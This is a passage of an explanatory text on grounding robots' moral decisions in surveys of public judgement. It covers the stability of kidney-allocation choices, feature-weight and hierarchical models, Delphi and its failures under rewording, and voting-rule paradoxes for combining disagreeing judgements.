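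Half of the participants used thresholds or weighed features in other ways that simple addition cannot represent. Some thought that time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. One participant considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, reasoning that a parent's death causes enormous suffering whether it leaves one child or two. Others ignored small differences between patients, or let the importance of one feature depend on another. For two participants, having children counted only if the patient or the children were young.

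Pairwise choices also hide people's reasons. Some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested that the patient would not look after a new kidney. Others counted it because they held the patient partly responsible for the illness. Both groups would probably pass over someone who had been drinking heavily until last month, but they might disagree about someone who had been sober for ten years. If a survey includes no such case, the two groups could give identical answers, and researchers could not tell from those answers how either group would judge the sober patient.

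People's choices also don't show how sure they were. Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. One chose a patient and added that they wouldn't sleep well afterwards, but a survey would have counted that choice the same as a confident one. Four participants changed their minds while explaining themselves. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life.

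Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these ways of thinking are. People's explanations may also differ from how they really decided, and the researchers found that participants often confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend. The conversation may have created some opinions instead of uncovering them, though this matters less if the aim is to collect considered judgements. Interviews seem most useful at the start, when designers need to learn which features, thresholds and reasons to include in a larger survey.

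### Asking again

Most surveys ask each person each question only once. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, then asked them again six to eight days later. On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a dilemma, typically by about two points on a seven-point scale. For 14%, the new rating was on the opposite side of the midpoint. Answers to other moral questionnaires are about as consistent.

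Boerstler and colleagues tested pairwise choices. Their participants decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, six of which came up in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeated cases harder to recognise. They measured stability as the share of times a person made their more frequent choice, so someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable.

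When easy cases were repeated, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On controversial cases, they changed their answers around 10–18% of the time, according to the paper's abstract. The rates for the four cases on which participants really disagreed were a little lower, between 10.3% and 14.2%. In the larger of the two studies, only 5 of the 52 participants in the analysis gave consistent answers on all six repeated cases.

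These percentages understate how often a repeated survey would get a different answer. They count how often a person departs from their usual choice, but when two answers are compared, either could be the unusual one. Someone who is 86% stable will give different answers on two random occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Pure guessing would also score well above zero for stability. In the larger study, a person who attended every session saw each repeated case 20 times, and if they had tossed a coin each time, they would have been about 59% stable on average.

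People do not seem to change their answers because they rush. In one case, they took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the others. A better explanation is that some choices are close. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much priority they gave each patient, and found that answers were less stable when the two patients' priorities were similar. This is a correlation, in small samples of people with nothing at stake. If it holds more widely, it is a problem for designers, because answers are less stable in the cases that reveal most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

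Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, two-thirds dropped out before their third session. Those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left, so the true rate of changed answers could be higher.

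In the 2025 study, researchers also tried to distinguish real changes of view from random slips. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. The longer the time between two sessions, the less the predictions agreed. If random slips were the only cause, sessions a day apart would differ as much as sessions a week apart. So some people's views, or at least their ways of deciding, probably changed.

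Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have become bored after hundreds of comparisons. A robot should follow the later answers in the first case but not in the second, and researchers cannot tell which it was from the choices alone. They could show people their earlier and later answers, and ask which they stand by and why.

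### Has the survey captured anyone's morality?

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, which limits any claim to have captured a person's morality. If someone chooses patient A 86% of the time, the best fixed prediction is A, which will be wrong 14% of the time. A model that appears to do better on such cases did so by chance or because it was trained on the answers used to test it.

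Boerstler and colleagues also found that people's judgements varied between sessions, which is a further reason for caution. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The gap would probably be wider in a fair comparison, because each model in the comparison between people was trained on all of that person's sessions and so contained less noise. A shortage of data does not fully explain why people disagreed with themselves, because models of a simulated respondent who followed fixed rules agreed on 88.6% of pairs.

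A group's results are steadier than one person's, provided that people waver independently. In one controversial case, participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time. By a rough calculation from the published figures, if the same 52 people answered again, their wavering would typically move that result by four or five percentage points, enough to reverse the majority. With 1,000 similar people, it would move by only about one point. Even in a large group, a shocking news story about a hospital robot could change many people's answers at once.

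A single survey can therefore support the claim that most respondents favoured an option on a certain date. Designers who claim that a system has learned what a particular person thinks is right also need evidence that the person answers the same way on other days. Boerstler and colleagues think that asking once is enough when people's preferences are clear or when 80–90% stability is acceptable, but not for policies about who gets a kidney. The kidney studies lasted no more than about two weeks, so they provide little evidence about how people's views might change over the years that a robot is in service.

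### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

AI laboratories have also begun to consult the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it intends the models to behave. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the rankings. Participants did not read the Model Spec.

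OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate support for the Model Spec, because the model had learned from data on human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

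The sample had familiar weaknesses, since everyone had to read English and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI deliberately picked requests on which people might reasonably disagree, which is nearly the opposite of how cases were chosen for ETHICS. But ranking replies, like choosing between outcomes in the Moral Machine, records people's preferences rather than their moral judgements.

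The survey therefore also asked people to rate criteria for a good reply from −10 to +10 and let them add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. In one request, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the reply to state a clear moral objection to discrimination, but also to keep a neutral, non-judgemental tone.

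Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter version of the data with at most four compatible criteria for each request. In the manager's case, this version dropped the moral objection and the neutral tone but kept a warning about legal risks and a point about the business advantages of women leaders. The researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. It is easier to apply, partly because, like ETHICS, it leaves out disagreement.

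They then tested whether the criteria could predict how 685 of the original participants and 297 new people would rank replies, including new ones. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's overall ranking more often, on about three-quarters of the pairs.

OpenAI weighed the changes that the survey suggested against its safety policy and practical constraints, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it admits that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in such public feedback. The participants informed its decisions but had no power to make them, which is about as much influence as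 Bonnefon and colleagues wanted survey data to have over moral algorithms.

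## Building a model that predicts the judgements

No survey can cover every situation a robot will meet. Suppose, for illustration, that ten facts matter when a patient asks a robot nurse for morphine, such as how bad the pain is and when the last dose was, and that each fact can take three values. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible cases. If 100 people each judged every case, at ten seconds per case, they would need more than 16,000 hours in total. Even then, the survey might leave out a fact that matters, such as whether a visitor has brought the patient painkillers from home.

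A judgement model uses people's answers about some cases to predict what they would say about others. Researchers usually fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest, because a model can closely match the answers it was fitted to and still fail on new cases. People sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, so even the best model will get some answers wrong.

### Adding up the features

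A feature-weight model gives each option a score, U, by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers often call this score a utility, though it measures only how strongly people favour the option. The model then turns the difference between two scores into the probability that someone picks A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

The probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal, about 0.73 if A's score is higher by 1, and about 0.95 if it is higher by 3.

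In an invented example, two patients need the same kidney. Each year of life gained adds 0.04 to a patient's score, and heavy drinking subtracts 0.5. Patient A would gain 20 years but drinks heavily, so A's score is 20 × 0.04 − 0.5 = 0.3. Patient B would gain 10 years and does not drink heavily, so B's score is 0.4. The difference is −0.1, so the probability of choosing A is P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1)), or about 0.475. The model therefore predicts that slightly more than half of choices will favour B. The weights also show how people trade one feature against another. Heavy drinking counts against a patient as much as losing 12.5 years of life (0.5 / 0.04), so A would have to gain 22.5 years to match B's score.

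A computer finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The model can then score any combination of the features, such as a patient who would gain 13 years, even if the survey asked only about 10 and 20. To predict yes-or-no verdicts, the designers replace U_B with a fixed threshold and fit the model to people's verdicts, so that P becomes the probability that a respondent calls option A permissible.

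Simple addition cannot represent the thresholds that some people described in the kidney interviews. Designers who know about a threshold can add a feature for it, such as "has waited more than five years". But this kind of model will not reveal a feature nobody thought to include.

### Fitting weights for a kidney exchange

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) fitted such weights to people's answers and put them into a matching algorithm. In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with one another. The algorithm looks for the swaps that give kidneys to the most patients. When several sets of swaps tie, it uses people's moral judgements to choose between them.

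They first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient a policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age was the most popular suggestion, with 80 responses in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably inflated the count. Health problems that people can partly control, such as those due to diet or drug use, came second, and other health problems came third.

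Another 289 people compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs, which produced 8,092 choices. The researchers gave each patient a score, p, using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing patient i over patient j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). This is the same formula as before, with U equal to the natural logarithm of p.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
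|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

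For example, the model predicts that people will choose the second patient over the third about 70% of the time, since 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103) ≈ 0.70.

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version with one weight for each feature. The published table seems to list this version's scores against the wrong patients, because three weights can produce those scores only in a different order. With the order corrected, the weights are about −2.4 for being 70 instead of 30, −2.0 for heavy drinking and −1.2 for cancer, and they rank the eight patients exactly as above. Adding up the weights therefore works well here, but each feature had only two values, so the survey could not have revealed a threshold.

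The scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another, not how much they think the choice matters. Almost everyone might prefer to save the patient who would live a month longer, other things being equal, without thinking that a month matters very much. The researchers similarly point out that although the first patient's score is more than four times the second's, saving the first patient is not necessarily four times as important.

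Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one with the highest total score. It never reduces the number of transplants to help a preferred patient, because the survey did not ask people to compare different numbers of patients.

In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary algorithm and the new one each found kidneys for about 61.7% of patients. The ordinary algorithm treated all eight types of patient alike, while the new one matched the most preferred type nearly twice as often as the least preferred. The difference mostly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type, since the others usually got a kidney anyway.

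The simulations gave almost the same results when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on). Only the ranking mattered, and a ranking is enough to break ties. But a robot that has to weigh a moral judgement against an hour's delay also needs to know how much worse one option is than another, which pairwise choices do not directly show.

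Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using these weights in a real exchange. The respondents may not have been representative, and the researchers think that patients, donors and hospital staff should help set the weights.

### Learning one person's weights from a few answers

A single set of weights for everybody hides the differences between people, but few people will answer enough questions to support a model of their own. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, dealt with this by estimating individual and group weights together. (Richard Kim, the first author, is not the Kim who objected to deriving "ought" from "is".)

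The model uses answers from the Moral Machine, with each dilemma translated into 18 features, such as how many of the people saved are old, female or doctors. Each respondent has a weight for every feature, and the usual formula turns the weighted difference between the two outcomes into a probability that the respondent will make the car swerve.

The model also assumes that the weights of a group's members are scattered around the group's average:

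w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_i is the list of person i's weights, w_g is the group's average, and Σ_g describes how much members differ and which weights tend to go together. For instance, people who care a lot about sparing infants probably also care about sparing pregnant women, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. The model is hierarchical because it has a level for individuals and a level for the group, and Bayesian because it starts from an expectation and revises it as evidence comes in.

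The model relies mostly on the group's average at first, and more on a person's own answers as they accumulate. Suppose a group's average weight for heavy drinking is −0.5, with a variance of 0.04 between members (all these numbers are invented). One member's eight answers suggest a weight of zero, but with so few answers, that estimate has a variance of 0.16. The model combines the two figures in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The precisions are 25 and 6.25, so the group's average gets 80% of the influence and the combined estimate is −0.4. If the same person gave 80 answers that still suggested zero, the variance of the estimate from their answers would fall to about 0.016, and the combined estimate would move to about −0.14.

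Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model using the first 13 answers of 10,000 Moral Machine users. They drew samples of 4 to 128 users, fitted the model to eight answers from each person, and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved steadily as the number of people grew. A model that treated each person separately did not improve, because it made no use of anyone else's answers. The hierarchical model also did better than two models that gave everyone the same weights, and the researchers attribute this advantage to its individual weights. They show the accuracies in a graph without stating percentages, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

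The researchers also compared the model's predictions with response times, using 22,451 answers from the United States. People took longer on average when the predicted probability was close to 0.5. The researchers had not used response times to fit the model, so this suggests that a prediction near 0.5 often reflects a choice that people find hard, and not just a lack of data.

The choice of group can cause errors. In the prediction test, the researchers treated everyone in a sample as one group, although the website had users around the world. A home robot that started from a national average would at first make poor predictions for an owner with unusual views, because the model would pull its estimates towards the majority view. The owner might have to correct the robot many times before its predictions improved.

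### When people let others break a rule

People also judge by rules, such as "no cutting in line", and make exceptions to them. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied which exceptions people accept. They wrote 25 short cases about queues at a deli, a bathroom and airport security. In one, a customer who has dropped his soup spoon asks the cashier for another without waiting. Others involve a diabetic who urgently needs sugar and a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes.

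Each participant read the cases for one location and said whether it was acceptable to cut in. The researchers kept the answers of 301 people who passed an attention check. The share of people who accepted cutting in varied gradually from case to case. If people had simply applied the rule, nearly everyone would have rejected every case. If they had allowed cutting in by anyone who did not want the queue's main service, the cases would have fallen into two clear groups.

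Awad and colleagues think people combine a quick rule with two slower kinds of reasoning. People consider who would be better or worse off, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation did the same thing. The researchers call the second kind universalisation. Participants rated each case on these questions, on a scale from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off). Of all the ratings, the universalisation rating correlated most strongly with the verdict.

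The benefit to the person cutting in seemed to have no effect on the verdict. That is odd, because the diabetic and a customer who just wants a sandwich differ mainly in how much they stand to gain. Perhaps participants considered the diabetic's need when they answered the question about universalisation.

To represent these judgements, the researchers extended an existing tool, the conditional preference network. Such a network stores preferences that depend on circumstances, for example "red wine rather than white if there is meat". It has no place for working out the consequences of an act, so they added one. Their version, the SEP-net, has three layers, for scenarios, evaluations and preferences. It reaches a verdict in three steps:

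1. Fix the scenario: where the queue is and why the person wants to cut in.
2. Estimate the evaluation variables, such as how much worse off the last person in the queue would be.
3. Look up whether cutting in is acceptable, given those values.

A direct link from the scenario to the verdict represents a quick rule, while a path through the evaluations represents slower reasoning. The researchers drew a direct link for location because verdicts at the airport differed significantly from those at the deli and the bathroom. But the reasons for cutting in also differed at the airport, so the location itself may not have caused the difference in verdicts.

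Other links are also uncertain. The researchers compared every pair of cases on seven ratings, 2,100 comparisons in all, to find out whether the reason for cutting in affected the evaluations. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would make about 105 look significant. The researchers also built the network from all 25 cases and did not report how well it predicts verdicts on new ones. The network is therefore better understood as a hypothesis about how people reason.

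The hypothesis could still be useful to a designer. For example, a hospital robot carrying blood for an emergency operation might find a queue of visitors waiting for the lift. No respondent has judged this case, but the robot could estimate how long the visitors would have to wait and what would happen if every robot with emergency blood went first. The published network could not make these estimates, because it has a fixed list of 25 reasons and its estimates came from participants. The robot would need another model to supply them.

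### Delphi and its training

A language model takes a description in ordinary words, so its builders don't have to list features in advance. The best-known one built to predict moral judgements is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) explains how it was made.

1. They merged four existing datasets of moral judgements by paid online workers into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has 1.7 million items. One of the four was ETHICS, the dataset that leaves out disputed cases.
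2. They used templates to turn the items into questions and answers, and added context to many of them, such as the person's situation or intention.
3. They started from T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They used a version called UNICORN, which had extra training on common-sense questions. Judging whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, depends on knowing that this is dangerous.
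4. They trained this model on the Norm Bank. For a situation, it had to produce a label (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". For a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", it had to produce agreement or disagreement.

The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many judgements people made. The researchers generated many of the items by rewording others, for instance reversing "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to get a statement that Delphi should reject. The workers were also mostly white, educated Americans. In one test, Delphi labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it offensive.

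Delphi handles some changes of context well. It labelled "killing a bear" as "it's wrong", killing a bear to save a child as "it's okay", and killing a bear to please a child as "it's wrong".

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on 1,000 cases held back from training, based on other online workers' decisions about whether each answer was plausible. That is a lenient test for disputed cases, because people may find both "it's rude" and "it's okay" plausible. For designers with small budgets, a more useful result is that Delphi reached 86.9% on the researchers' automatic measure with only 0.1% of the training examples (fewer than 2,000), compared with 93.2% for the full set. The base model had evidently learned much of what it needed from ordinary text.

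### Failures under rewording

After its release, Delphi was open to the public on a website, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million queries. Some of the answers were absurd. According to Nautilus, "becoming a robot" was bad but "becoming a cyborg" was acceptable. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* varied only the amount that parents spend on Christmas presents for their children. Delphi's answer was "reasonable" for $15, "okay" for $15,000 and $15 million, and "wasteful" for $15 billion. Visitors also easily got racist and sexist answers, and within days the website added a disclaimer.

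The developers tested the effect of wording more systematically. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often those about poor or homeless people, or people from countries such as North Korea. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", Delphi disagreed with only 0.2%.

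Some of those failures may be due to ambiguity. The statement that "people from North Korea have the right to" do something can be read as a moral claim or as a claim about North Korean law, and the legal claim may be false. The researchers suggest that Delphi had learned both how things are and how people think they should be. Whatever the cause, a robot's designers would have to word the input as carefully as a survey question, because a small change can alter the verdict.

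Justified exceptions are another weakness. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi had trouble judging acts that might be illegal. Its developers gave the example that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light. But people might well excuse someone who runs one in an emergency. The SEP-net is meant to make this kind of difference explicit.

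The developers tried two remedies. For Delphi+, they also trained the model on people's corrections of its answers to 78,131 queries from the website, many of them about race or gender. The failure rate on the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

The other remedy, Delphi-Hybrid, adds written rules. It breaks a description into parts, rephrases it, and runs Delphi on each version. It then applies rules based on ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". When the verdicts conflict, an algorithm searches for the largest consistent set, and the majority verdict in that set becomes the final one. Delphi-Hybrid's final verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was negative. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on difficult queries from the website and fell by 2.0 points on ordinary cases.

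The written rules reflect Rawls's later view that principles of justice should also correct people's judgements. But the robot is supposed to follow ordinary people's judgements, and whenever a rule overturns an accurate prediction of those judgements, it follows Gert instead.

### Is morality too personal to predict?

Jiang and colleagues disagree with critics who argue that morality is personal and that trying to build it into machines is therefore futile. They accept that moral differences are important, but cite research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that has found strong similarities between people's moral systems. They conclude that it may be possible to teach machines what people widely agree on. They also acknowledge that Delphi is not ready to guide anybody's decisions, and describe it as a model of people's moral judgements, not of what is right.

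The reply answers the claim that there is nothing general to learn, but it does not show that Delphi learned what people share, because judgements by American online workers are not enough to establish which views are common to humanity. Delphi's wording also conflicts with its developers' description of it, since "It's wrong" reads as a moral verdict rather than a prediction that most of the people asked would call the act wrong. A robot's designers can avoid this problem by having the model predict the percentage of people who would call an act wrong, which also records how much people disagree.

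### General-purpose language models

Researchers now rarely need to train a special model like Delphi, because they can describe a case to a general-purpose language model and ask for a verdict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on language models that can act, has a section on moral judgement and behaviour in such models. It describes an acting system as a language model plus a "harness", a program that writes the model's instructions, processes its answers and calls other tools. In a robot, the harness could send the model a description of the morphine request and prompt it to estimate what share of the public would want the robot to give the dose.

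In its developers' tests, Delphi was more accurate than the general-purpose models. On the Norm Bank, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5%. GPT-3, an older model, scored 60.2% without any examples and 82.8% with examples in its instructions. GPT-3 is unlikely to have been better at moral judgement than GPT-4, so much of the gap probably came from unfamiliarity with the Norm Bank's labels. Both GPT-4 and Delphi are now old, so new tests are needed to measure how well current models agree with people.

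Even an accurate general-purpose model has drawbacks as a predictor of people's moral judgements. Its developer trains it to follow the company's own rules about good answers, and these rules may influence its predictions of public opinion. The developer may also replace the model with a new version, which could change the robot's verdicts even though nobody's views have changed. Designers should keep to one version and check it against their own survey before relying on it.

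### Comparing the models

| Approach | Data needed | Range of cases | Explaining a verdict | Typical failure on an unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared feature weights | Thousands of choices for a few features | Any combination of the chosen features | Weights show what each feature contributed | Ignores a fact that is not among its features |
| Individual and group weights | A few answers from each of many people | The same, with predictions for each person | Weights for the person and the group | Pulls people with unusual views towards the average |
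| Rules with exceptions | Verdicts and ratings of consequences | One rule and its exceptions | Shows which consequences led to the verdict | Has no entry for a new reason, or estimates its effects badly |
| Delphi | 1.7 million items, though fewer than 2,000 gave most of the accuracy | Almost anything in a short description | A short phrase, with more detail in the hybrid version | Changes its verdict after a small change in wording |
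| General-purpose language model | No moral survey for training, but one for checking | Almost anything, including long descriptions | Can produce reasons, which may not match how it reached the verdict | Gives a fluent and confident answer that may be wrong |

The models that handle the widest range of cases are also the hardest to inspect. With a feature-weight model, a hospital can see how much each feature contributed to favouring one patient, and can object if drinking counts for too much. A language model may give an equally clear explanation, but changing the explanation will not necessarily change its next verdict. For a decision that comes up often and depends on a few known facts, such as which patient a robot should visit first, feature weights are probably the better choice.

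Designers can also combine the two. A language model could read a description of the case and estimate its features, such as how long the visitors at the lift would have to wait. A model fitted to survey answers could then weigh those features. People could inspect the weights, but errors in the language model's estimates would still affect the result.

The visitor with painkillers would be a problem for all of these models. A feature-weight model would return the same probability as if the visitor were not there. A language model would take the visitor into account, but might never have been trained on a similar case. Either model could still return a probability far from 0.5, so a confident prediction does not show that a case is familiar. The designers therefore need to check separately how closely a new case resembles the ones people have judged, and they can put the least familiar cases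 into the next survey.

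## Combining judgements that disagree

Suppose a judgement model predicts that 55% of a hospital's patients would let the robot nurse give the morphine and 45% would call it wrong (invented figures). Even if the prediction is perfect, somebody still has to decide how the robot should act on that split, since it can only give the morphine or withhold it.

It helps to find out what the two sides disagree about. Some patients may disagree about the facts, such as whether this dose could stop someone breathing. A pharmacist's answer to that question is more reliable than a vote. If 15 of every 100 respondents favour the dose only because they think it cannot hurt anyone, accurate information could turn a majority of 55% into a minority of 40%. Others may accept the same facts but disagree about what matters, such as whether a patient's request counts in favour of the dose if it was made in agony.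 Or they may agree that relief and safety both matter but disagree about how much, and so about whether to accept a 1% risk of serious harm to spare the patient an hour of pain.

Baum and Slavkovik call uncertainty about the facts "descriptive" and uncertainty about what matters, or how much, "moral". They describe a formula that handles both by giving each option *a* an expected value:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c)

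Here *c* is a possible state of the world, *v* is a moral view that scores the option in that state, and Pr(*c*, *v*) is the probability assigned to that state and view together. Medical evidence can supply the probability that a dose is dangerous, but where the probability of a moral view could come from is much less clear. A designer might use the share of respondents who hold the view, but a view isn't 30% likely to be right just because 30% of respondents hold it.

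### Two voting paradoxes

Majority voting, which looks simpler, can give inconsistent answers even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a robot says "You're doing well" to a man who is struggling to sort his pills. Three respondents all agree that the remark is wrong if it deceives him and he would object to it, and not wrong otherwise.

| Respondent | Does it deceive him? | Would he object? | Is it wrong? |
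|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority affirms each condition, yet a majority also denies that the remark is wrong. This problem belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a group decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2002 paper by List and Pettit on such inconsistencies.

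A robot that predicted the majority's answer to each condition and then applied the rule would avoid making the remark, although two of the three respondents see nothing wrong with it. Counting the final verdicts fits the proposal better, since the robot is supposed to follow people's judgements of right and wrong. But the robot may then have no explanation that most people accept, because most respondents would reject "it isn't deceptive" and most would reject "he wouldn't mind".

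Rankings cause a different problem. Suppose three patients rank the options in the morphine case, where refusing means the robot stops looking for a doctor.

| Patient's main concern | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick decision | Give | Refuse | Keep calling |
| No overdose | Refuse | Keep calling | Give |
| A doctor's approval | Keep calling | Give | Refuse |

They prefer giving the dose to refusing it, refusing it to calling, and calling to giving it, each by two to one. Every option loses to another, so there is no majority winner. If the robot compared two options and then compared the winner with the third, the result would depend on which pair it compared first. It would choose calling if it started with giving and refusing, but it would give the dose if it started with refusing and calling.

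Seth Baum (not the Kevin Baum who wrote with Slavkovik) attributes this paradox in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. One solution he considers is to count how strongly people hold their views. If the first two patients barely prefer refusing to calling and the third strongly prefers calling, calling may be the best choice. But this requires a common scale for different people's feelings. It also fails for what psychologists call protected values, which people refuse to trade against anything. One patient may hold that a machine must never give an unapproved drug, and another that nobody may ever leave a person in agony. An accurate measure would give these opposing views infinite strength. Designers could cap the strength of every view, but that would misrepresent these two.

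Other voting rules can break a cycle, though not always in the same way. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, shown here with the robot nurse's options in place of the original letters.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Give | Refuse | Keep calling |
| 4 | Give | Keep calling | Refuse |
| 9 | Refuse | Keep calling | Give |
| 4 | Keep calling | Give | Refuse |
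| 2 | Keep calling | Refuse | Give |

- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Calling wins with 25 points, against 24 for refusing and 20 for giving.
- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is calling. Four of its six supporters move to giving, which beats refusing by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, the 12 to 11 for giving over refusing. Refusing then wins.

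In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet four desirable conditions unless one person's preferences always prevail. The conditions are that the rule works for any set of rankings, produces a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks two options only by how people compare those two. Conitzer and colleagues say that the usual response is to give up the last condition.

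Giving it up causes a practical problem for a robot, because its options change from one minute to the next. Under the Borda count, the 23 voters choose calling. If the drug cupboard is locked and the robot can't give the dose, they choose refusing over calling by 13 to 10. The robot would then refuse instead of calling a doctor, because it had lost an option it was not going to take anyway.

### A voting system for driverless cars

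In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a complete procedure that uses answers from the Moral Machine website and doesn't require choosing among these rules.

1. **Collect comparisons.** They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. A list of 23 features describes each outcome.
2. **Model each voter.** Voter *i* gets a list of feature weights, β_i. The probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is Φ(β_i · (x − z)), where Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) does the same job as the formula in the kidney models.
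3. **Summarise.** The average of all the voters' weights becomes a single model of society. This happens in advance, since a car about to crash has no time to consult a million models.
4. **Choose.** In an emergency, the car scores its available options with the average weights and takes the highest. It does so only if it cannot avoid the dilemma by technical means and the law does not settle the matter.

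Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the option with the highest average score will win, or at least tie, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. The Borda count and many other common rules meet these conditions. They also proved that under the Borda count, removing some options does not change the choice as long as one of the original winners is still available, so the locked cupboard would not affect the result.

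The guarantee applies only to votes generated by the summary model. That model gives each option one score plus random variation, so it cannot contain a cycle. If each of the three patients above gives their best option 1, their middle option 0 and their worst −1, every option averages zero, and the cycle becomes a tie before any voting rule is applied. The theorem therefore does not show that the voting rules would agree about the real voters, who may disagree in ways that make the rules produce different results.

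Averaging also gives some people more influence than others. In an invented example, two voters' weighted scores favour option A by 0.2 each, and a third voter's scores favour option B by 1. The average favours B by 0.2, although two of the three voters prefer A. As with the kidney scores, a large difference between a person's scores for two options shows that the person chooses consistently, but not necessarily that they care more.

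Noothigattu and colleagues tested the summary on 3,000 dilemmas. Its choice matched the winner of a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Because this test compares models with models, it shows how much is lost by averaging but not how often the car would do what people judge right. The researchers say they could not test the individual models this way because nobody knows what the 1.3 million real voters would jointly choose. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, the models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. Moral Machine users made far fewer comparisons. A related project on distributing donated food, in which many participants answered up to 100 questions, predicted individual choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

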